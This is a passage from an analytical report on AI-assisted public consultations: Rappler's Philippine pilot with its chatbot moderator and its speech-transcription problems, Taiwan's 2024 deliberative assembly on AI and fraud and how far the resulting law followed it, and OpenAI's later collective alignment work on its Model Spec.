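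Rappler added spoken sessions so that people less comfortable with technology could take part. It had good reason to expect such people. In *ATIS PONDER ON I.T*, Angelo described a separate MovePH project with the Ati, an Indigenous people of the islands of Panay and Guimaras, whose older members admitted they had little interest or skill in using modern gadgets. Many of them could have joined a conversation in a village hall but not one in a chat room.

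OpenAI's speech recognition software, Whisper, transcribed the spoken discussions so that a language model could process them along with what people had typed. Rappler said that this combined the quantitative side of survey research with the depth of focus groups. It also wanted to know whether people would express their views differently in speech and in writing. In its October article, Rappler reported which format participants preferred, but not whether their opinions differed between the two.

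### Small groups of similar people

Rappler chose small private groups whose members shared demographic characteristics. Its main argument was that staff could then trace each policy idea back to what participants had said. A reader can check an idea against the whole transcript of a ninety-minute conversation among ten people, but would need another piece of software to check it against ten thousand comments. Rappler hoped that being able to check the ideas would give people more confidence in the process.

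Grouping similar people can also make them more willing to talk. A farm worker may say less about losing a job to automation if a manager is in the room. When a group of farm workers raises a concern, organisers also know whose it is, whereas they could miss it in the averaged results of a large mixed consultation.

The drawback is that participants hear less from people unlike themselves. At vTaiwan's September meeting, a member of an immigrants' organisation explained why a statement that seemed to defend immigrants was prejudiced. If the organisers had put the person who wrote it in a group of like-minded people, the statement might have become a recommendation without anyone objecting.

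Rappler's design combined the groups' views later, in writing. The preliminary report describes a stage in which each "cohort", or group of similar participants, generates ideas. The process then called for combining and refining these ideas into policies. Rappler's articles about the pilot describe no session in which one group responded to another's ideas. Participants therefore deliberated within their groups, while the software and staff did most of the comparison between groups.

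That comparison was difficult. According to the attendee's notes, the Rappler team listed three challenges at the Demo Day: language, participants' knowledge of AI, and how to measure whether ideas were coherent or contradictory. For example, a group of lawyers might want companies to keep records of all chatbot conversations so that courts can investigate harm, while a group of LGBTQ students might want companies to delete them. Both ideas make sense, and each might have everyone's support in its own group, so somebody has to notice the conflict and decide what to do about it. Polis would at least have shown how many people in each group supported each proposal, but a focus group produces no such count.

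### Who took part

Rappler said participants came from all over the Philippines and from various sectors. It found some of them at its own events, including the Social Good Summit on 16 September, where attendees could connect to the chat room during the launch. The summit took place in a hall in Metro Manila. Speakers included Hillary Clinton and the Philippine chief justice, as well as Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had exposed the company's internal research.

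Rappler then tested the chat room during its roadshow in Iloilo, which opened on 6 October at a campus of the University of the Philippines. About 300 students, media workers, government employees and academics attended, though Rappler does not say how many joined a consultation. Anyone else could sign up for the online sessions at 5 pm or 9 pm on 17 October, or ask by email to take part.

This took the pilot beyond the capital, but it favoured people who already followed Rappler or had come to an event about technology. Speeches at the events may also have made participants more likely to raise the same subjects with Rai. In Iloilo, for example, an information officer from the social welfare department described social media posts that exposed the identities of abused children, and a professor called for clear rules on AI in universities.

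Not every speaker at the Manila summit wanted more regulation. Julie Posetti, a researcher at the International Center for Journalists, said that every government wants to control the flow of information, and that people should think twice before inviting governments to regulate it. Rappler named transparency as one of the key concerns among participants in its consultation. It recruited them through its own events and readers, so the consultation can't show how common that concern is among Filipinos, though it may well be common.

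The focus groups alone would probably not have met OpenAI's requirement of 500 participants. Focus groups usually have six to ten people. If Rappler's did too, its first 15 sessions involved 90 to 150 people, and the surveys would have had to supply the rest. The findings on moderators and policy ideas come from the smaller group of focus group participants.

### Why people preferred a human moderator

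More participants found the human-led discussions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and felt heard in them. Participants recognised that Rai had more potential to scale, since opening another chat room costs a newsroom far less than training another moderator.

Rappler called this preference "initial feedback", and the evidence for it was thin. Only four of the 15 sessions held by 19 October had both a human moderator and Rai. The other 11 had only Rai, so most participants by then had no human-led session to compare it with. At six to ten people per session, those four sessions would have involved about 24 to 40 people. Rappler's October and January articles give no percentages for the preference.

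The two kinds of session also differed in more than the moderator. With a human moderator, people could speak aloud, use a Philippine language and, in some cases, sit in the same room, while with Rai they typed. Participants who preferred the human-moderated sessions might have liked talking more than typing, or liked the company of other people, and not minded who asked the questions. Some may also have been polite, because the moderator they were praising worked with the organisation collecting the feedback.

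A fairer test would have a person and a chatbot moderate identical text-only rooms without telling participants which was which. That would show whether a person asks better questions. People may trust a human moderator because they know a human is listening, so the test would not measure trust very well. Someone describing how online abuse affected their family may reasonably want a person to hear it, even if the chatbot asks good questions.

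Rappler tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and language models have since become much better at following a long conversation, so the finding about engagement may be out of date. The finding about feeling heard is likely to remain true for longer, because whether participants feel heard depends partly on who they believe will act on what they say. OpenAI reported that some participants across its ten projects were nervous about using AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how organisers were using it.

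### From a remark to a rule

The 15 sessions produced 95 "initial policy ideas", or about six per session. Rappler took this as a sign that language models can process the views of many different people, in speech and in writing. But a language model will produce as many policy ideas as its instructions ask for, so a count of ideas can't show whether they were good or whether participants recognised them as their own.

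In January 2024 Rappler repeated its October figure as "at least 95", although it had kept holding sessions until November. Either the later sessions added little, or Rappler had not updated the total.

Neither article quotes any of the ideas. The attendee's notes from the Demo Day give the subject of one early draft, "human oversight / liability", without its wording or the discussion it came from. An invented example can show how a remark might become a rule on that subject, and what it could lose on the way:

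1. A teacher tells her group that a chatbot gave a pupil dangerous medical advice, and that nobody at the company answered when she complained.
2. Rai asks who should be responsible in such a case. Two others in the group reply that a person should be, not a machine.
3. Rai summarises this as a concern about accountability.
4. Rai drafts a policy idea: "AI systems should have human oversight, and developers should be liable for harm."

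Most people would agree with the draft, but it is too vague to enforce. It doesn't say which systems need oversight, or whether a person must approve every answer or only look into complaints. Nor does it say who would decide that harm had occurred, or whether the company that trained the model or the business that put it in an app should pay. It also leaves out the teacher's most practical complaint, that she could not reach anyone. A rule requiring companies to answer safety complaints within seven days would be closer to what she said, and a regulator could check whether they complied.

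Rappler found this weakness in its real drafts. It wrote that language models were limited in "generating enforceable constitutional policy ideas" and that human experts would have to supply the detail and nuance. Rappler was probably using "constitutional" in the AI developers' sense, where a constitution is a written set of principles for a model to follow. At the Demo Day, an OpenAI speaker had asked the teams how to write a constitution, or rules of behaviour, that would be useful in practice and hold up in unusual cases.

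OpenAI had limited its grants to rules that engineers could test on a model. Rappler asked how AI should be "governed", which invited ideas outside that limit. Engineers cannot test a liability rule on a model, for example, because it also governs courts and companies. Some of the drafts may have looked weak to OpenAI because they were suggestions for a legislature.

Bringing in experts creates a new problem because they decide what a vague sentence means. A lawyer for an AI company and a lawyer for a consumer group could turn the draft on liability into very different rules, and each could say theirs came from the public. One solution is to show the finished rule to the people whose remarks inspired it and ask whether it is what they wanted. OpenAI reported that another of its ten teams, Collective Dialogues, found that the public still saw an AI-assisted process as trustworthy and legitimate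 when it included a step without AI, such as expert editing or a final vote.

### When the transcript is wrong

Rappler's clearest technical finding was that Whisper made errors when transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, and some of these errors significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said. Tagalog is the basis of the national language, Filipino. Binisaya, also called Cebuano, is widely spoken in the central and southern Philippines, and Hiligaynon is the main language of Iloilo, where Rappler had taken its roadshow.

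Whisper's list of supported languages included Tagalog but not the other two. When someone spoke Hiligaynon, the software had to match the sounds to words from a language it supported. Many Filipinos also switch between English and a local language within a sentence, which makes transcription harder.

Rappler's articles give no examples of the errors, but an independent test from the same summer does. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool* (2023) found that Whisper could drop a consonant when one word ended with the same sound that began the next. It transcribed "hanggang ngayon" ("until now") as "hanggang ayon", dropping the "ng" sound at the start of the second word. Since "ayon" is also a Tagalog word, used to express approval, a spell-checker would not flag it. A reader could miss that a problem was still going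 on and see a hint of agreement instead.

Whisper could also repeat one line for a long stretch of a recording, sometimes for minutes. A person reading the transcript would notice the error at once, but a language model summarising it might treat the repetition as emphasis. The transcript would also be missing what the speaker said during that time.

Other errors are harder to notice because the text reads well. Allison Koenecke of Cornell and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia checked thousands of short recordings for passages that Whisper had made up. They judged nearly 40% of these made-up passages harmful or concerning because the added words could misrepresent the speaker, Fortune (2024) reported. In one recording, someone talked about a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

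Developers said that Whisper tends to invent text during pauses, background noise or music, according to ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. A group discussion at a public event has plenty of pauses and noise. OpenAI recommended against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", where mistakes could lead to bad outcomes. A consultation meant to produce policy is close to such a context, even if OpenAI had not promised to adopt the results.

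These errors undermine one of the main advantages of small groups. Rappler wanted staff to be able to trace each idea to its source, but an idea drawn from a faulty transcript will still match that transcript. Someone checking a strange proposal would find the sentence it came from and conclude that a participant had said it. Only someone who understands Hiligaynon could catch the error, by listening to the recording.

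The errors also affected the people Rappler had introduced spoken discussion to help, those who found a chat room difficult. The language model received an exact record of what someone typed to Rai in fluent English, but the same opinion spoken in Binisaya might have been garbled before the analysis began. If organisers combined both kinds of data without checking for errors, OpenAI would receive a more accurate record of confident English speakers' opinions than of anyone else's.

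Having people correct the transcripts would solve much of this. Rappler's guidelines allow staff to use AI for transcription only with human oversight, and a Philippine newsroom should be able to find people who speak these languages. But someone who knows the language would have to spend time on every hour of speech, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive. Reading each summary back to the group before people leave, and asking what is wrong with it, would take less work but would catch only some of the errors.

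Chua, Burce and colleagues at De La Salle University in Manila wrote in 2025 that accurate speech recognition was still scarce in the Philippines, especially for local languages such as Filipino. They developed a system for Tagalog-speaking children, whose speech is harder to transcribe than adults' because their pronunciation and pace vary more.

There is similar evidence from India. OECD's *Global AI Speech Recognition Models Fail Indian Languages, Impacting Critical Services* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes a national benchmark on which systems from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had high error rates in Indian languages and dialects. Several of those languages offer companies a larger market, with many times more speakers than Hiligaynon, so it would be a mistake to assume that Hiligaynon had fared better by 2026. However, neither study measured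 Hiligaynon or Binisaya, so anyone planning a new consultation in those languages should first test current software on local recordings.

### Could someone manipulate the consultation?

Rappler ended its October account by warning about online consultation in general. It argued that organised mobs and disinformation networks had already taken over online civic spaces by manipulating public opinion, and that even a survey might "be merely measuring the impact of systemic manipulation".

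Organisers of a consultation face two dangers. Some participants might be fake, or might be real people whom a campaign has paid or instructed. Or every participant might be genuine and sincere, but some might hold beliefs they got from a disinformation campaign. Better security can help with the first danger but not the second.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that had produced large numbers of short, fake political comments for TikTok and Facebook in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* reported that OpenAI had linked the campaign to a public relations company in Metro Manila. Beltran wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that many of the comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The campaign targeted social media, and Rappler mentions no attack on its own pilot, but the same method would work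 against any consultation that accepts short anonymous comments.

Small groups offer protection against this. A program can submit a thousand survey responses in minutes, but each fake member of a focus group has to keep up a conversation for 90 minutes and answer questions that nobody could know in advance. If the group meets in person, the attacker has to send a human being. If several people in a group of ten repeat the same phrases, the moderator will probably notice.

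The protection against fake participants is weaker in the chat room. Participants were anonymous to each other and joined by registering on a website. In 2023, building a program that could pass as a Filipino participant for ninety minutes would have taken some effort, but current language models can do it easily. Rappler could require proof of identity, but that would make many people reluctant to speak, particularly in a country where critics of those in power have faced organised harassment. It could also ask a trusted local group to confirm that participants are real without passing on their names. A news organisation with regional partners can arrange this more easily than a company recruiting strangers online.

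Small groups also give each successful intruder more influence. One planted participant makes up a tenth of a group of ten, while an attacker would need 100 fake respondents to make up the same share of a 1,000-person survey. Because a focus group has no vote, a persistent speaker can also have a disproportionate influence on the final ideas unless the moderator makes sure others get a turn. Rappler's surveys could in principle have helped check whether one group's idea had wider support, but they were the part of the design most exposed to automated responses.

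Small groups do less to correct sincere people who have been misled. A good moderator can ask where someone learned something, a question surveys seldom include, and another member may know that a story is false. But Rappler grouped people by shared demographics, and people in similar circumstances often see the same posts. If a false rumour has spread among overseas workers' families, a group of those families may confirm it. Mixing the groups, or giving participants factual material before the discussion, would deal with this better. Whoever writes the material would have some influence over the outcome, though, and Rappler would have to be careful because it has campaigned publicly against the technology companies.

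After the pilot, Yvonne Chua (2025) reported in *Newsrooms reinforce fight vs disinfo with AI tools* that disinformation and harmful content had surged in the Philippines over the previous year.

### What Rappler did with the tools afterwards

Rappler now uses the name Rai mainly for another product, a chatbot that answers readers' questions from Rappler's stories and from databases that its researchers have checked. The newsroom used it to explain elections. Rappler says this Rai is "vastly different" from the focus group moderator of 2023 and can run on language models from different companies. Later reports about Rai's accuracy or popularity therefore do not show how well the moderator worked.

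The newer chatbot is part of a wider effort to depend less on technology companies. Hapal told DW Akademie that Rappler's traffic from Facebook had fallen significantly in a year. In late 2023 the newsroom launched its own app, Rappler Communities, where readers can talk in chat rooms. Software monitors the rooms around the clock for rule violations, and a human moderator decides how to respond. Rappler reported that staff later presented the app to more than 300 student journalists and their advisers from Eastern Visayas, another region far from Manila.

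aiDialogue itself also continued. Hapal said that local governments had used it to consult residents and had then drawn up local policies. He named no town or policy in the interview, so it is hard to judge how much the residents' answers mattered. Rappler also found paying customers for market research with the same tool. When the interviewer asked whether a traditional representative survey would be more reliable, Hapal replied that such surveys have limits too and that aiDialogue could complement them with qualitative information.

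Consulting residents on local policy is a more modest use of the tool than setting rules for AI worldwide, and the tool is probably better suited to it. A mayor who asks residents about waste collection already has the authority to change it, and local officials can tell when a drafted policy makes no sense. The language problem remains, since residents of a town in Panay will want to discuss its affairs in Hiligaynon. Local use also adds a risk, because a government that pays for a consultation may choose a question that avoids its own failures. Publishing the questions and anonymised answers along with the policy would let residents check both.

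## What changed when Taiwan's government ran the deliberation itself?

While vTaiwan's volunteers were preparing their consultation for OpenAI in the summer of 2023, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was running its own consultation on AI, without the OpenAI grant. The minister was Audrey Tang, who had led the Uber consultation. In March 2024 the ministry texted people at random to invite them to discuss AI and false information online. Four technology companies then responded at a meeting.

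By the end of July, Taiwan had an anti-fraud law with new duties for advertising platforms. Some of these duties resemble proposals the assembly supported. But officials had introduced others before the assembly met, and several do not match anything in its published results.

### The first assemblies, in 2023

The Ministry of Digital Affairs became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project in May 2023. The partners held public deliberations on how AI should behave or be governed, which they called alignment assemblies. In the ministry's *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang counted four assemblies that year, only one of which took place in Taiwan. The other three were an online vote around the Summit for Democracy, a survey of 1,000 Americans with OpenAI, and Anthropic's project to write principles for a model with public input.

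The government's deliberation grew out of the Ideathon, a contest whose entrants imagined living with AI in 2040. Tang told OpenAI staff in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI* that only people who had completed an entry would be invited to vote on Polis, since they would probably write better statements. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes. Researchers at National Chengchi University chose six workshop topics based on the statements that divided voters, and 95 people attended the workshops in Taipei and Tainan. Each workshop opened with a short play. In one scene, an office worker with ten hours to spare before a deadline enters a design contest with a picture made largely by AI.

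In a draft web page, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, the organisers acknowledged the exercise's limits. More than 60% of participants worked in digital technology or design, and about 87% were under 50. Their recommendations were broad, such as regular public hearings, identifying codes on AI-generated work and AI literacy courses. The organisers also noted that any effect on policy depended on the responsible agencies, and that participants in such events rarely have the energy to keep checking. Tang later told technology companies that the 2023 process had produced a constitution for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model.

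### An invitation to 200,000 phones

Online fraud was a serious political problem in Taiwan by 2024. In *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, the Control Yuan, Taiwan's state watchdog, counted more than 20,000 telecom and online fraud cases for 2023, a record. Some scammers used famous people's faces in social media advertisements. In *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*, Chung and Chung describe a fake Facebook advertisement featuring Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

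Tang has since described the assembly as a response to such advertisements, in a country that would not accept top-down censorship. At the time, the ministry asked about the broader subject of "information integrity", which covers whether people can find accurate and reliable information. Its examples included invented government documents and face-swapped photographs. None of the four discussion questions was specifically about fraud or advertising. One was whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more closely. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards.

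Tang had told OpenAI in 2023 that Taiwan reserved random selection for its most controversial topics because it was expensive. This time the ministry paid for random selection and commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford University to run a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject and answers again.

The numbers that people usually cite are 200,000 invitations and about 450 participants. Both are correct, but they describe different stages of recruitment, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* makes clear:

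1. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers from 111, a number reserved for government messages.
2. It received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9%.
3. Organisers selected people from these replies to match the population by gender, age and region.
4. On 23 March 2024, 447 people attended both sessions.
5. Of these, 436 completed both questionnaires, and the published percentages come from them.

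Tang has said that "thousands volunteered", but there were only 1,760 replies. Tang also described the group as statistically the same as the wider population, which is too strong. About 88% of the group had at least a college education, and nearly 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the ministry's benchmark of 53.6% for Taiwanese workers. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which would not correct either imbalance. They also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals directly through companies and online networks, so the sample was not entirely random.

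The participants still resembled the general public much more closely than those in the earlier consultations did. For example, 29% were 60 or older, an age group that online events often miss.

### An afternoon with an automated moderator

Seven scholars advised the organisers on the reading material, which set out arguments for and against each proposal. On the day, participants watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each and met online in 44 groups of about ten people. Digital practitioners made up 12 of the groups.

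Stanford's software moderated the discussions. It kept a queue of speakers, limited their time, prompted quiet members to speak, checked for abusive language and produced a live transcript. Tang compared it to "a glorified chess clock" and said that AI also helped summarize all the groups' discussions the same day. The software had a narrower role than Rappler's Rai, which also drafted rules.

Participants rated the software highly for fairness, giving it an average of 8.12 out of 10 for how equally people took part. They rated the group discussions themselves at 7.01, compared with 8.00 for the session with experts, which suggests that moderating software that shares out speaking time does not necessarily help a group make progress on its subject.

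Each group also agreed on two questions for the panel of eight experts. Many were practical, such as how Taiwan could enforce fines against foreign companies, whether the fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules, and how a government could judge whether content was true without suppressing speech.

Tang later said that participants had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea would "bubble up". That description fits the questions for the experts better than the policy proposals, which the organisers had written in advance. In vTaiwan's online vote, by contrast, participants had written most of the statements.

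### What participants supported

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted any score of 6 or more as support. The table gives some of the main results. The "before" figures are the "after" figures minus the changes the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
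| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate standards | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that cause harm by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

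Support fell for most proposals, though usually by a few points from a very high level. The exception was the demand to disclose algorithms, which lost a third of its supporters. The ministry concluded that deliberation had made people more cautious, but it did not explain the larger drop. Participants may have heard that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help scammers avoid detection, but it is hard to tell how much the deliberation contributed without a comparison group that skipped it.

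The results do not settle the first question, whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them. Since 85.3% gave platforms primary responsibility and 86.2% gave it to the government, at least 71% must have supported both. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that about 85% wanted stronger self-regulation by platforms. That figure alone could easily suggest that the public preferred self-regulation, but support for government responsibility was just as high.

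The ministry also had an interest in some of the answers. One proposal, with 87.9% support, was to add information integrity tests at the AI evaluation centre the ministry had opened in December 2023. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, which had helped set up the centre, also co-commissioned the assembly. The proposal may well be sensible, but an outside organisation would have been a better choice to write the question.

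### The companies respond

On 17 April the ministry presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI sent Teddy Lee, from the team that continued the company's work on public input. It had sent nobody to vTaiwan's public meeting seven months earlier.

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang asked the companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and cite its sources, to temporarily suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and to mark AI-generated material with watermarks or a signed record of its origin.

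The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Google had launched a YouTube tool in March for creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content, and was putting invisible watermarks in images from its own models. OpenAI added a record of origin to its images, but Lee acknowledged that a screenshot would remove it. Microsoft sent written comments supporting labels "in important scenarios".

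On suspensions, Meta's Max Chen said that AI-generated content is not necessarily harmful. Meta removed content that broke its rules, however it was made, and could eventually remove accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation. Tang asked Google when YouTube would begin to penalise creators who did not disclose their use of AI. Google's representative, Anita Chen, said she would have to find out.

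Tang then asked the companies to let the evaluation centre test their models before release in Taiwan. Lee suggested access through OpenAI's existing programme for researchers and said he would ask what more was possible. Meta pointed out that anyone could test its openly released models. Google preferred to supply documentation and raised concerns about trade secrets. After Tang explained that the centre wanted to send prompts to a model and did not need the model itself, Anita Chen agreed to consult her colleagues. The ministry later wrote that the companies had a positive attitude to having their models evaluated, which overstated Google's answer.

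No company agreed to change a product because of the assembly, but the companies had to explain their policies to an official who could ask follow-up questions. They also had reason to take the meeting seriously. Tang said the ministry had become the regulator of large online advertising platforms that week, and that a coming anti-fraud act would include some of the measures under discussion.

### How much of the anti-fraud law came from the assembly?

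The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). That was 47 days after the assembly and 22 days after the meeting with the companies. Parliament passed it on 12 July as the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. The government had been working on fraud since long before the assembly. The Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) says officials drafted the act and three related laws to carry out the government's existing anti-fraud guidelines.

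*Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide to the act by the law firm Winkler Partners, lets readers compare the platforms' duties with the assembly's published proposals.

| Articles | Duty or penalty | Closest proposal at the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 | Publish company details; foreign platforms appoint a representative in Taiwan | None, though groups asked how to enforce fines abroad |
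| 30 | Verify advertisers and funders, adopt a fraud prevention plan, report yearly on removals | None |
| 31 | Show who placed and paid for an advertisement | None |
| 31 | Disclose an AI-generated likeness of a person in an advertisement | Labels on AI-generated content |
| 32–33 | Remove suspected scams within 24 hours of notice, or share liability for victims' losses | None |
| 32–33 | Suspend the suspected advertiser's account | Suspension of users who seriously violate standards |
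| 37–38 | Keep data for investigators; protection from lawsuits for platforms that comply | None |
| 39–40 | Fines of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million; restricted access in serious cases | Heavy fines for misuse of AI |

The act's rule on AI-generated likenesses is the closest match to the proposals, but it applies only to likenesses of people in advertisements. Participants wanted labels on AI-generated content across a platform. The provisions on suspensions and fines also differ from the proposals because they apply to fraud whether or not it involves AI.

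Shared liability predated the new act. In late 2023 Tang described a recent amendment under which a platform that ignored notice of a scam advertisement could owe the victim the full loss. Chung and Chung also report an earlier rule requiring fake investment advertisements to be removed within 24 hours, with a fine of NT$120,000 per violation. The new act extended this approach to other kinds of fraud. Officials drew on Britain's Online Safety Act for the test of which platforms are large enough to regulate, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準總說明*.

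In 2025 Tang said that the assembly's main recommendation had been digital signatures on social media advertisements, to show who paid for them. Such a recommendation would strongly link the assembly to Articles 30 and 31, but the official results do not include it. In the April meeting, Tang mentioned digital signatures as one way to verify that content was genuine. The official summary says that participants leaned towards an anonymous digital ID for every user, which is quite different from publicly naming advertisers. The law does not require digital signatures either. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容* lets platforms verify advertisers in several other ways, including a one-time password or a bank account check.

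The ministry made a more modest claim in its 2024 report, that the feedback from the public and the companies "aligns with" the draft act, and the evidence supports this. The assembly may have helped the government defend the bill, and it could have influenced the rule on AI-generated likenesses. A draft of the bill from before 23 March would show whether officials had already included that rule.

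### Has the law worked?

The platforms' duties to verify and name advertisers took effect on 1 January 2025. In May the Ministry of Digital Affairs issued its first fine, against Meta, for two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had commissioned and funded them. Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025) gives the total as NT$1 million, about US$33,000. The ministry's English announcement gives NT$50,000 for each advertisement, but this is probably a mistake for NT$500,000, since the legal minimum is NT$200,000.

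Taipei Times (2025) reported in June that Meta, Google, LINE and TikTok had submitted fraud prevention plans and had to publish transparency reports by the end of the year. These reports count removed advertisements and suspended accounts. A rise in removals could mean platforms are catching more scams or scammers are posting more, so the counts can't show whether the public is losing less money. In December 2025 parliament increased the penalties for fraud and lowered the threshold for a high-value case from NT$5 million to NT$1 million, according to Taipei Times (2025). Legislators evidently thought the original act was not enough, although these changes mainly concerned criminals and financial accounts.

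A proper evaluation would compare losses from scam advertisements on the regulated platforms with losses from scams the platform rules don't cover, such as phone calls. Even a large reduction in losses would be weak evidence of the assembly's value, because little of the law can be traced to it.

Tang told the companies that the ministry aimed to hold at least two assemblies a year. A new minister, Huang Yen-nun, took over soon afterwards, and it is unclear whether the ministry kept to the plan. Tang was still using the March 2024 assembly as an example in talks the following year.

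### Why the two consultations ended differently

Ordinary people gave their views on AI in both the 2024 assembly and the Taiwanese part of Recursive Public, which took place six months apart, but the two differed in most other ways.

| | Recursive Public in Taiwan | Ministry's 2024 assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Volunteers reached through networks; 212 online, about 40 at the meeting | Mostly random invitations; 447 attended |
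| Question | How AI should handle human rights and local culture | What platforms and government should do about AI and false information |
| Respondent | None | The ministry and four companies |
| Result | A report to OpenAI | A meeting with companies, and some overlap with a new law |

Tang emphasises selection, and has contrasted the assembly, which sampled the whole population, with vTaiwan, which relies on people who choose to take part. Random invitations probably helped, because a company could not easily dismiss the results as the views of activists. But they do not explain what entered the law. Nothing in the act corresponds to the most popular proposal in the table of results, that generative AI should use diverse sources, while the act does include a duty to name an advertisement's sponsor, which was not a published proposal. vTaiwan had also changed the rules for Uber, even though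 its participants selected themselves.

A better explanation is who was being asked to respond. The ministry had authority over advertising platforms and could bring companies to a meeting, while vTaiwan could only invite OpenAI. Government involvement was not enough by itself, though. The same ministry had run the 2023 workshops, where the questions were broad and no agency had agreed to answer the recommendations.

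In 2024 the ministry was also preparing a bill, and it asked the assembly about duties that a government can impose on platforms. vTaiwan's question about culture was much harder to turn into law, and it was addressed to a company that had made no commitments. The bill's timing gave the assembly its best chance of influence, but it also makes that influence hard to prove, because the government already planned to regulate fraudulent advertising.

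## Did OpenAI, Taiwan or the Philippines act on the results?

Few duties in Taiwan's anti-fraud law match anything the 2024 assembly supported, even though the digital ministry that ran the assembly also regulated the advertising platforms. The influence of the two 2023 pilots is even harder to find because OpenAI paid for them without saying which of its decisions they might affect.

A consultation changed a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. The best evidence would be a draft rule from before the consultation, a later version, and an official's explanation of the differences. A citation by a decision-maker is weaker evidence, because it shows only that they read the results. Publication of the results proves little, because every grant required a public report.

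### What OpenAI took from the pilots

OpenAI cited both pilots in its January 2024 review. It credited Rappler with showing that speech recognition tools struggled with major Filipino languages, and concluded that such tools may serve people in the global majority badly even when organisers include those people. It listed Recursive Public among three projects whose designers looked for proposals with strong support across polarised groups. It also drew on the project's roundtables, where people were interested in using AI to improve democratic processes but cautious about how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers.

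These lessons are about how to consult people, and none is a rule that participants wanted ChatGPT to follow. The evidence that polarised groups can agree came from another grant project, Collective Dialogues. Every guideline written with American participants in that project had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans.

In the review, OpenAI also promised to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and "encoding" it into its models, and to run pilots using the grant teams' prototypes. It gave this work to a new Collective Alignment team. When VentureBeat published *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*, the team had two members, Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, and was looking for an engineer and a scientist.

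In a talk that April, published as OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Lee said the team was bringing several of the prototypes into how OpenAI develops and releases models. He did not name those prototypes. He described five of the ten grant projects as examples, and neither Recursive Public nor Rappler's aiDialogue was among them.

The collective alignment team's work continued, but it is unclear whether the team still exists as a separate unit. By August 2025 OpenAI was calling collective alignment "a research effort", and Eloundou was still working on it. The seven-person mission alignment team was a different group, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission. OpenAI broke up that team in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

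### The 2025 study

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. This partly filled the gap that Aviv Ovadya had pointed out at the Demo Day, because people outside the company now had a public text they could ask it to amend. In February 2025 OpenAI announced a major update, which it attributed to outside feedback and its own research (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

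The first attempt to carry public input all the way into the rules came in August, with OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). It worked like this:

1. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, on subjects where people disagree about the best answer.
2. For each prompt they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and scored criteria for a good response. They could add criteria of their own.
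3. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.
4. Where the two rankings differed most, the team looked for changes to the rules that would bring them closer. A researcher proposed some changes and a language model proposed others.
5. OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

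The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the rules, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. Having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec would test this by showing how far agreement falls.

OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside because of principle or feasibility. The details come from summaries by other companies. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, regardless of topic, party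 or politician.

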